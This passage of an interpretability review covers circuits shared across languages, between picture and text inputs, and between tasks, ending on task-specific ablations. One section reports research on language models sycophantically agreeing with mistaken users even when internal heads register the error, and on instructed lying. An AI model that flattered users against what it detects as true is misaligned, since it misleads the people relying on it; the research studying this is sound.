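Two studies from August 2026 tested a wider range of languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared 29 languages in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts ask directly for a verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she". They patched each attention head in turn and correlated the effect sizes between languages.

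Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between pairs was 0.59. The heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair also divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in similar ways. Similarity was much lower between these languages and the four whose verbs don't change: Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. English fell in between. In all six models, it was closer to the first group in comparisons that involved the third-person singular, where English verbs add "-s".

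Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether a language requires the operation. The low similarity for Danish or Chinese is weak evidence for this, because changing the pronoun in those languages doesn't change the right answer. Patching therefore has little to restore, and small, noisy effects would correlate poorly whatever the model does. The shift within English is more convincing, although the same problem could contribute to it.

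We also need to know how similar the circuits from two samples of one language would be. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits for English agreement using words from different frequency bands, with three independent draws of prompts for each band. In all five models, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws of the same band. An average correlation of 0.59 between languages could therefore be close to the maximum that sets of 50 prompts allow, or well below it.

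Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the test that Ferrando and Costa-jussà had used. They trained a single direction a to control a grammatical choice in one language, then applied it to others. If b is the model's internal state on one sentence and s its state on the contrasting sentence, the edited state is

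b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The edit gives b the position of s along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The study covered number agreement, pronoun gender and a type of embedded "what" question in up to 15 languages and four models. Directions from one language worked significantly better in other languages than on unrelated constructions or arbitrary pairs of words. They also generally worked better when the two languages had more similar syntax.

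Similarity between languages also affects which other units they share. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports more overlap between English and French than between either language and Chinese. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), even neurons selected for being specific to one language overlapped strongly between Indonesian and Malay. They also overlapped between Chinese and Japanese, which share characters, so some of this overlap may come from the writing system.

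### Features for grammar and meaning

Attention heads often have several roles, so two languages could use the same head to represent different things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense from the models' activations. They then found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features with the most influence on each classifier.

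The intersection over union (IoU) of these sets between languages reached 0.5 for some properties. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Different properties, such as past tense and plural number, shared on average only 14 per cent of their multilingual features. Ablating every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the classifiers' accuracy for Llama to 61 per cent, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64 per cent, so a few features accounted for most of the drop.

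A classifier can depend on a feature that the model doesn't use. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed single features while the model translated sentences. This often switched the tense, number or gender of the translation without altering the other properties. For some properties, though, changing one feature wasn't enough, and the edits sometimes produced nonsense. The autoencoders were trained on mostly English text, so although they could reconstruct activations in other languages, they may have missed features that English doesn't need.

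In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how features combined to produce the answer. To do this, they replaced the MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that is easier to interpret. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large".

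To test this account, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength.

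Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified circuits. Mostly the same features are therefore active in each language, but their influence differs between languages, so comparing circuits would show less sharing than comparing which features are active.

### Where in the model languages share most

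Lindsey and colleagues also measured which features were active on paragraphs and on their French and Chinese translations. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, the overlap (IoU) between translations was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. The results for components are consistent with the low overlap in the last layers. The MLP blocks that Qwen2-0.5B needs for English endings are in its last four layers. In Gemma 2B, the last MLP block contributes notably more to agreement in Spanish than in English and contains neurons specific to languages other than English.

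The middle layers could simply be translating everything into English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training 12-layer models on different mixtures of five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is language l's share of the texts that activate the feature. H is zero for a feature that responds to one language and highest for one that responds equally to all. The average was highest in the middle layers whether English made up 90 per cent of the training data or 20 per cent. A model trained on the other four languages without any English showed the same rise and fall.

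English can still have a special position in a model trained mostly on English text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features.

Harrasse and colleagues didn't find this pattern in a model with only four layers, where all layers had similar scores. In their larger models, circuits for determiners (words such as "the") remained largely language-specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found a different arrangement in Llama 3.2 1B, with features shared by 9 to 15 languages concentrated in the early to middle layers and language-specific features in the middle to late layers. The definition of a language-specific feature may explain part of the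 conflict. Early layers have many features for single tokens, which lower the overlap between translations but don't necessarily represent a language.

It is also unclear whether sharing increases with model size. Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap in Claude Haiku 3.5 than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Gidi and colleagues found no consistent trend for agreement in models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, although sharing tended to grow during the training of one BLOOM model. Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more because they have fewer parameters, but found no significant effect of size. Larger models may share more between languages when representing the meaning of whole paragraphs, but not when handling grammar. However, the evidence for an increase comes from comparing only two models.

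## The same question about a picture and about a text

Translated prompts still consist of tokens the model learned from text. A picture and a written description of it have less in common than a prompt and its translation, so they are a harder test of whether the model uses the same circuit for a task when the form of the prompt changes.

Most vision-language models turn a picture into the same kind of vectors that a language model uses for words. In the usual design, described in *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a separately trained image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. A connector, often a linear map or a small network, then converts these vectors into the space of the language model's token embeddings. The resulting image tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence, which passes through all the layers of the language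 model. PaliGemma-3B, studied in *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), turns a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 image tokens.

The same attention heads and MLP blocks therefore process both pictures and text. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector for several models, leaving the language model unchanged, and most of these models could still describe pictures reasonably well. Every component that handled the image tokens had developed through training on text. But this doesn't show that a given task uses the same components whether its input is a picture or text.

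### Five tasks in two forms

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits a model uses for text and for pictures. They wrote five tasks, each with a text version and a picture version. In the counting task, the model sees "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of such objects and has to count the trees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for text and then for pictures.

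| Task | Text | Picture | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of objects | The objects | 79 / 71 | 49 / 66 | 89 / 73 |
| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | Image of the calculation | 99 / 68 | 26 / 23 | 99 / 88 |
| Colour by position | Description of a row of objects | The row of objects | 87 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 76 / 46 |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 74 / 68 | 83 / 45 | 81 / 67 |
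| Sentiment | Description of a scene | The scene | 97 / 93 | 98 / 70 | 99 / 93 |

Text gave better results in 13 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were Pixtral's results on counting and colours.

To find each circuit, Nikankin and colleagues paired every prompt with another from the same task that had a different answer, and scored the model's units by attribution patching with integrated gradients. The units were attention heads and single MLP neurons at particular token positions, so a head could be in a circuit at some positions but not others. They kept the smallest set of top-scoring units whose faithfulness exceeded 80 per cent on prompts not used in the search. The text circuits contained 1 to 20 per cent of the units and the picture circuits 3 to 20 per cent. The picture circuit was larger in every combination but one, as we would expect if pictures take up more positions.

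### Overlap at the data, the question and the answer

Nikankin and colleagues divided each prompt into the data (the text or picture), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. The question has nearly the same wording in both forms, so its positions are easy to match. A patch of a picture has no counterpart in a text, so for the data they ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons each circuit used.

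They adjusted the intersection over union (IoU) for chance:

normalised IoU = (IoU − IoU of random circuits) / (1 − IoU of random circuits)

The random circuits are the same size as the real ones, so 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical circuits. The overlap averaged close to 0 for the data, 0.12 for the question and 0.38 for the answer.

The result for the question is the most surprising, because the model reads almost the same words in both cases. Differences in circuit size may partly explain it. In Qwen2-VL, the factual recall circuits contain 2 per cent of the units for text and 8 per cent for pictures, so their IoU can't exceed 0.25. The adjustment for chance doesn't remove this limit. However, much of the size difference probably comes from the data positions, so it's unclear how much this difference lowers the overlap for the question.

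The higher overlap at the last token is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it appears, because both forms of a task have the same kind of answer.

### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the parts of the two circuits were interchangeable. For text prompts, they kept the data and answer parts of the text circuit but replaced its question part with that of the picture circuit. They copied no activations between prompts and changed only which units stayed intact while the model processed the prompt. They did the same for picture prompts and averaged the two results. The scale ran from the faithfulness of a circuit with random units in the exchanged part to the faithfulness of the original circuit.

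Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of random units, even though the researchers let the replacement units work at every data position.

Redundancy could explain why different units are interchangeable when processing the question. Suppose ten heads can carry the word "tree" from the question to the end of the prompt, and any four of them are enough. The search could select four of them for text and a different four for pictures. The circuits would then share few heads, but either set would work for both. The data positions are a different case because the inputs themselves differ. A head that combines the pieces of a written word may not be useful for processing a patch that shows part of a tree.

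Nikankin and colleagues also interpret the result as redundancy, and it resembles the pool of interchangeable mechanisms that Hanna and colleagues proposed for grammar. The few units the circuits share could instead account for most of the result. Exchanging the question parts after removing the shared units would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Feeding later representations back into earlier layers

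The exchange tests suggested that the accuracy gap arises mainly at the data positions. Nikankin and colleagues therefore measured how closely the image tokens resembled the tokens of the equivalent text at the same layer. The similarity increased with depth, but by the time it was high, much of the needed information had already passed from the image tokens to later positions. The model might answer more accurately if it could use the image tokens' later-layer representations in earlier layers.

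They tested this with a technique called back-patching:

1. Run the model on a picture and its question, and store the representations of all the image tokens at a later layer.
2. Run the model on the same prompt again, but replace the image tokens' representations at an earlier layer with the stored ones.
3. Let the model continue from there to its answer.

The image tokens thus go through some layers twice. Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers, copied one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time, and reported the best setting for each model and task. For example, the best setting for sentiment in Gemma copied the five layers centred on layer 23 to the five centred on layer 3.

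Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap between pictures and text. Pixtral's improvement on sentiment was 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total improvement across all 15 combinations. The average is also likely to be too high if the researchers chose the settings on the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, back-patching improved accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points, again after a search over settings.

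The improvement could come from extra processing rather than closer alignment with text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the data tokens in text prompts and found smaller improvements in about 79 per cent of cases. This control is weak where text accuracy is already high. Qwen2-VL solved 99.2 per cent of the typed calculations without the patch, so its accuracy could rise by at most 0.8 points. Repeating the patch up to ten times gives better evidence against a general benefit from extra processing, because accuracy fell after the first patch in all but one combination. But the researchers suspect that repeated patching produces representations unlike any in the model's training, which could hide such a benefit.

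Back-patching hardly helped with factual recall. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 2.4 in Pixtral and 1.8 in Gemma, although Pixtral's gap was 38 points. In Qwen2-VL and Gemma, the text control did better at more than half of the layer pairs.

### Recognising something and recalling a fact about it

A model shown a picture of an athlete can't say which sport the athlete plays unless it recognises them, whereas the text version of the question gives the name. To separate recognition from recall, *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) used only pictures whose main subject the model could name. Gemma-3-12B then answered 40 per cent of questions correctly both with pictures and with text. This suggests that much of its gap in the earlier comparison came from recognition, although the two comparisons used different questions. Even so, 11 of the 14 models tested did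 worse with pictures than with text.

Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching to find which attention and MLP sublayers the models rely on. With text, all the models used early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last token. With pictures, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two sets of layers, but three models from the LLaVA family used only the middle-to-late layers at the last token.

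For Gemma-3-12B, this finding seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the data positions. However, Venhoff and colleagues compared whole sublayers instead of single heads and neurons.

Venhoff and colleagues also tried back-patching on questions that the LLaVA models got wrong and the original language models got right. It recovered 13 per cent of the difference in accuracy. Copying MLP outputs from the language model's run on the written name recovered 35 per cent at positions chosen by attribution and 16 per cent at random positions, so back-patching did no better than the random baseline. This isn't an exact replication, because they used one fixed range of layers per model instead of searching for the best.

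Their explanation is that LLaVA models recognise the subject too late to use the early layers that recall facts about it. In line with this, a simple classifier could identify the object in a picture from the early layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from later layers in the LLaVA models. Asking the models to reason in writing first also helped most of them, raising accuracy with pictures from 28 to 43 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B.

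### Whether image tokens are late or early

Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with text representations from many layers, not just the same layer. Even at the input, image tokens were most similar to text from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. The team confirmed this pattern in six existing models, including Qwen2-VL-7B. Low similarity to text at the same early layer could therefore mean that image tokens already resemble text from later layers, which complicates the idea that they become similar to text too late.

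They also found that image tokens change very little from layer to layer. Shanbhag and colleagues reported the same for PaliGemma-3B, and found that copying image tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 barely changed the output, while doing the same with text tokens changed it greatly. But the small effect of copying image tokens may only mean that the model no longer uses them by layer 15. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing image-token computations in early or late layers often has little effect on accuracy, but that accuracy falls much more when the replacement extends to the middle layers. Information may pass from the picture to the text in those middle layers.

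If image tokens already resemble mid-layer text at the input, back-patching may improve accuracy for a reason other than earlier alignment. That would cast doubt on the claim that the improvement comes from better alignment with text, though not on the improvement itself.

### Text that comes before the picture

In Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, the data come before the question. Each position in these models can attend only to earlier positions, so the question can affect the image tokens only when it comes first. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studied this effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, using pictures of coloured shapes.

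They found a direction in the image tokens that marks an object as relevant to the question. When they asked how many green shapes there were and added this direction to a blue cross, the model counted the cross as well. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such edits changed the answer in about 60 per cent of counting prompts and nearly all yes-or-no and spatial prompts. A direction calculated from one task usually worked on the others, but the spatial direction didn't work well on counting. The tasks therefore share a signal for relevance, which would not show up in a comparison that used only prompts with the picture before the question.

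Later layers also strengthened the property the question asked about, such as an object's shape or colour. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens to prevent further changes, the model became less confident in the right answer, even when they froze them only in the last layers. This is consistent with the finding that models tolerate replacements in late layers, because a model can lose confidence without changing its answer.

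Placing the question before the picture tends to make answers worse. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered accuracy in four of five models and made almost no difference in the fifth, Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt. When the question came after the picture, blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking attention to the picture did not lower it. When the question came first, blocking attention to the question had no effect, but blocking attention to the picture lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Repeating the question on both sides of the picture recovered most of the lost accuracy.

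Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that placing the question first reduced accuracy, and they used activation patching to trace the problem to a narrow group of middle layers. A circuit for answering questions about pictures may therefore depend on prompt order, so its overlap with the text circuit could change if the question came first.

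### The gap in newer models

The accuracy gap persists in newer models, at least for pictures of written problems. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemma4-31B scored 76.1 per cent with text and 66.0 per cent with images of the same text. Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 82.0 and 77.8 per cent. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the gap was only 2 to 3 points.

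Misreading doesn't seem to be the main cause of errors. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 92 per cent of the wrong answers to pictured MATH-500 problems came after the model had read the text correctly. But some of those problems may be too hard for the model even as text, so this figure doesn't show how much of the gap between picture and text accuracy arises after reading. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that large or standard fonts can almost eliminate the gap, which suggests that legibility still matters.

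The size of the gap also varies between models. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports a gap of 6.0 points for GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 1.1 points for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B on a subset of them. These results measure only accuracy, so a model with no gap could still use separate circuits for pictures and text if both worked equally well.

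## Sycophancy, lying and repeating what the prompt says

Most of the tasks compared so far are things a model is supposed to do. When an unwanted behaviour shares heads with other behaviours, removing those heads to suppress it may change the others too. Researchers have studied this for agreeing with a mistaken user and for repeating words just because they are in the prompt.

### Heads that respond to a wrong answer

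A model that sycophantically agrees with a mistaken user may miss the mistake, or detect it and agree anyway. Pandey argues for the second, because the heads that respond to a user's mistake are largely the same ones that respond to any false statement.

The study used three kinds of prompt. In the sycophancy prompts, the user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The prompts for what Pandey calls factual lying are questions about whether a statement is true or false. For instructed lying, one prompt contains an instruction to be dishonest and assert a wrong answer, and the contrasting prompt contains an instruction to answer truthfully. Each task uses different questions, so shared subject matter can't produce the overlap.

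A head's score is the size of the difference in what it writes to the residual stream under the two conditions of a task:

score of head h = ‖Wₕ(v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the averages of what the head carries to the last token in each condition, and Wₕ is the matrix that turns this into the head's output.

The task names are misleading. The sycophancy score compares users who are right with users who are wrong, whether or not the model agrees with them, so it identifies heads that respond to a mistake. Factual lying doesn't require the model to lie. The overlap between the two tasks therefore mainly reflects heads that respond to a wrong answer presented in two ways. A control in Gemma-2-2B supports this reading. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that involved judging correctness, the overlap with sycophancy stayed at 13 of the top 15 heads. When the task didn't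 involve judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5.

### Overlap in twelve models

To count as shared, a head must rank among the top √N of a model's N heads on both tasks, write in a similar direction on both, and have a causal effect confirmed by patching. In larger models, though, Pandey patched the shared heads only as a group. A fourth criterion, an effect on the model's behaviour, is a separate test because the largest models don't clearly meet it.

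Sycophancy and factual lying shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads (median 67 per cent) in twelve models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every overlap was far above chance. Sycophancy overlapped less with instructed lying, the only task that requires the model to lie. The two shared 40 per cent or less of their top heads in five of the seven models tested.

The overlap also depends on how heads are scored. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of the top 32 heads were shared when ranked by difference in output, but only 3 of the top 15 were shared when Pandey ranked them by the effect of patching each one. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the patching results were much closer to those from difference in output, with 10 and 11 of the top 15 heads shared.

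Path patching provides the best evidence that the tasks share more than a set of heads. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the effects of individual connections correlated above 0.97 between each pair of the three tasks.

A list of shared heads doesn't show whether tasks use those heads in the same way. Many of the same heads rank highly when the user states an opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. But the direction for opinions is nearly perpendicular to the one for factual mistakes, with a cosine below 0.14, compared with at least 0.43 between sycophancy and factual lying. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks made Llama-3.3-70B agree with opinions less often, but pushed Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreement.

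### Removing the shared heads

When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, going from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to users, not what it knows.

This result is hard to reconcile with a circuit shared by both tasks. The heads were selected partly because they respond to false statements, but the model judges statements just as well without them. They may carry a copy of the error signal that the model uses when a user asks for approval, while other components supply the true-or-false answer.

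The effect on deference also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. The model's accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at 50 per cent, but that is no better than guessing if half the statements are true, so the lack of change doesn't show that the heads are irrelevant to knowledge.

### Sufficient without being uniquely necessary

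Pandey describes the shared heads in the largest models as causally sufficient but not uniquely necessary. The sufficiency test copies the heads' outputs from prompts where the user is correct into prompts where the user is mistaken, and measures how much of the difference in the model's response this restores. The necessity test replaces the heads' outputs with averages. The table gives the effects as percentages, with the effects for random heads in brackets.

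| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4 (1.0) | 12.9 (0.5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 (0.7) | −5.2 (0.1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 (−3.4) | −20.1 (−3.4) |

"Sufficient" means less here than in the usual test of faithfulness, because the rest of the model keeps running. Even so, the shared heads restore only about 13 per cent of the difference in the 70-billion-parameter models. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that these heads could do the task alone.

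Pandey ran a test closer to the usual one on four smaller models, ablating all the attention heads and then restoring the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads brought agreement back to the intact model's level. In Phi-4, restoring a single head produced agreement on 41 per cent of prompts, but the intact model agrees on only 1 per cent, so this circuit isn't a faithful account of the model.

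Pandey attributes the failed necessity tests at 70 billion parameters to redundancy, with other heads making up for the loss. This is plausible, since backup heads do the same in IOI, but the tests don't identify any heads that take over. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey adds that sycophancy, at 3.5 per cent, was too rare to change much. That explanation is weak, because a low rate leaves plenty of room for an increase, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised the rate by 27 points. However, this edit also removes whatever other components write in that direction, so it doesn't show that the shared heads are the source.

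If redundancy is the right explanation, the shared heads are one of several routes to the same result, and calling them "the circuit" overstates their role. Finding the same heads for two tasks would then mean that the model can use this route for both tasks, but not that it needs the route for either.

### Training a model to be less sycophantic

Training can change one behaviour more than another even when the two share heads. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. From the older model to the newer one, the rate of sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

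Pandey also trained two small models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that discouraged sycophancy. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. A classifier trained to recognise users' mistakes from the models' activations was about as good at recognising false statements after this training as before. The training therefore changed how the models responded without removing the signal that a statement was false.

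Editing the signal directly was less selective. After the training, removing the sycophancy direction reduced the measured gap between true and false statements by 18 per cent in Mistral and 54 per cent in Gemma. Before the training, the same edit had slightly increased the gap in Mistral.

The results for 70-billion-parameter models come from two versions of one model, and the comparison of connections across all three tasks covers only Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4. Both sets of results need replication in other model families.

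### Repeating a word because it is in the prompt

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "contextual entrainment" for a model's tendency to favour tokens merely because they appeared earlier in the prompt. After "Japan is in Asia", for example, a model becomes more likely to place Greece in Asia. Even a random word such as "Promotion", placed before an unrelated question, becomes a more likely answer. Entrainment doesn't need a repeated token to trigger it, unlike the copying that induction heads do.

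Niu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B by giving each head an on-off switch and training the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off few heads. They did this separately for 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, and found between 30 and 110 of the model's 1,024 heads for each. Turning off the 36 heads for capitals moved the distracting city from an average rank of 38 among possible next tokens to 1,290, compared with 1,757 when there was no distraction. The correct city stayed first throughout.

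Each relation produced a different set of heads, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. But their search also produces different sets for the same relation. Five more runs on capitals found between 60 and 96 heads, and the IoU between runs was only 0.32 to 0.55. We would therefore expect different sets even if every relation used the same mechanism.

### Testing the heads on other relations

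A better test is to find heads using one relation and ablate them on another. Zheng and Shi (2026) did this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* with 19 relations in four families: associations, attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. Their prompts put a true but irrelevant fact before the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is".

They measured the logit difference between the correct and the distracting answer, which they call the margin. The effect of ablating a set of heads is

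recovery = (margin after ablation − margin before ablation) / (margin without the distraction − margin before ablation)

where both the "before" and "after" margins are for the prompt with the distraction. A recovery of 1 means that ablation restores the whole loss. The next table gives the average recovery for sets of 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| How the heads were chosen | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Search on the same relation | 1.40 |
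| Search on another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
| Search on a relation in a different family | 0.84 |
| Search on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| At random | −0.09 |

Heads found with an unrelated relation still recover most of the loss, which is strong evidence against separate mechanisms. The relation itself also matters, but choosing one from the same family adds little. After adjusting for how easily each relation recovers, Zheng and Shi estimate the same-family advantage at 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.236.

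The mixed search shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search appeared in at least one single-relation set, but 19 random sets would together contain about 63 of them.

Zeroing heads does more than undo the distraction, since some recoveries exceed 1. In a less disruptive test, Zheng and Shi replaced the mixed-search heads' outputs at the answer position with the outputs the same heads gave on the prompt without the distraction. This recovered 60 per cent of the loss, compared with 6.5 per cent when they did the same with heads that the single-relation searches had rarely found.

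These common heads aren't uniquely necessary either. When Zheng and Shi excluded all 80 of them and took the next 80 from each family's ranking, the average recovery was still 0.96. They describe the result as a mixture of a common component and smaller contributions from the family and the relation. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Less copying with fewer side effects

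A common component would be useful if removing it reduced entrainment for many relations without harming other abilities. To test for harm, Zheng and Shi gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about other relations with no distraction. The intact model had the correct answer among its top three predictions 82.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 84.1 per cent after removing the mixed-search heads and averaged 78.5 per cent after removing the heads for a single relation.

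They suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that help recall facts of that kind. This doesn't fully explain the damage, because removing the heads for capitals reduced the same measure from 86 to 42 per cent on questions about which constellation a star belongs to.

Removing the mixed-search heads did not impair spelling correction or translation from examples. On harder tasks that required learning arbitrary pairings from the prompt, the share of correct answers in the top ten fell from 67 to 61 per cent, so some of the heads may also support useful attention to the prompt. Zheng and Shi report these side effects only for Llama-3.1-8B, so they need checking in other models.

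A separate study, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026), supports the existence of a common component. Liu and Chu measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes when it is already in the prompt. They searched for heads on 16 relations in six models and kept those found for at least half the relations, which were 2 to 4 per cent of all heads. Removing these shared heads reduced the average increase in log-probability per token from 2.02 to 1.11, while removing each relation's own set of heads reduced it to 0.05.

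When Liu and Chu removed the shared heads, accuracy on questions without the extra sentence fell by 2.3 points, compared with 6.8 when they removed the relation-specific heads. Removing the shared heads therefore had fewer side effects, but it eliminated only about half of the entrainment. In Zheng and Shi's study, removing the common heads worked as well as removing the relation-specific ones, perhaps because they removed more common heads. When they removed 40 heads instead of 80, or about 4 per cent of the model, their recovery was also only half as large.

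These experiments don't test whether the heads behind entrainment also contribute to sycophancy. All four studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could compare the two sets of heads in that model and test whether removing one set changes the behaviour linked to the other.

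## Six unrelated tasks: does removing one task's circuit harm only that task?

If a circuit is the part of a model that performs one task, removing it should harm that task more than any other. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks that have much less in common than the relations in the entrainment studies. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, covered only attention heads and MLP blocks. In the latest version, they compare these components with single neurons in five models, and the answer depends on whether they remove heads and blocks or neurons.

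### A circuit for every example

Each task has 1,000 prompts, and each prompt has a corrupted twin with a different answer.

| Task | What the model should do | How the corrupted prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | It contains another addition problem |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One changed word reverses the answer |
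| IOI | Name the person who receives something | The two names change places |
| CopyColors | Choose the lettered option that gives an object's colour | The options are in a different order |
| ARC Easy | Answer a simple science question with lettered options | The options are in a different order |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder science question with lettered options | The options are in a different order |

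The last three tasks are more alike than they seem from their subjects. In the two ARC tasks, both prompts in a pair require the same scientific knowledge, and only the letter of the right option changes. The comparison therefore mainly finds units that connect the right answer with its letter and may miss those that recall the science.

Li and Subramani studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B. For every prompt, they scored all the units and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They did this once with components as the units and once with MLP neurons.

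They measure consistency by how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit:

Reuse@P = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, and S is the set of components that appear in at least a fraction P of the example circuits. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are in S, that example scores 90 per cent. Components picked at random would almost never recur in half the examples, so their Reuse@P would be close to zero.

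Li and Subramani ran the whole procedure with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025). RelP calculates gradients once, treating attention weights and some other nonlinear parts of the model as constants, while EAP-IG averages gradients over several points.

### Consistent components, specific neurons

Under EAP-IG, the median Reuse@P across models and tasks was 88.6 per cent for components and 3.9 per cent for neurons. Nearly the same components matter from one addition problem to the next, but most of the neurons are different.

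The ranking reverses for specificity. The next table gives the specificity gap and necessity. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's. Necessity is how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

| Units | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap, ablating with zeros | Specificity gap, ablating with averages |
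|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
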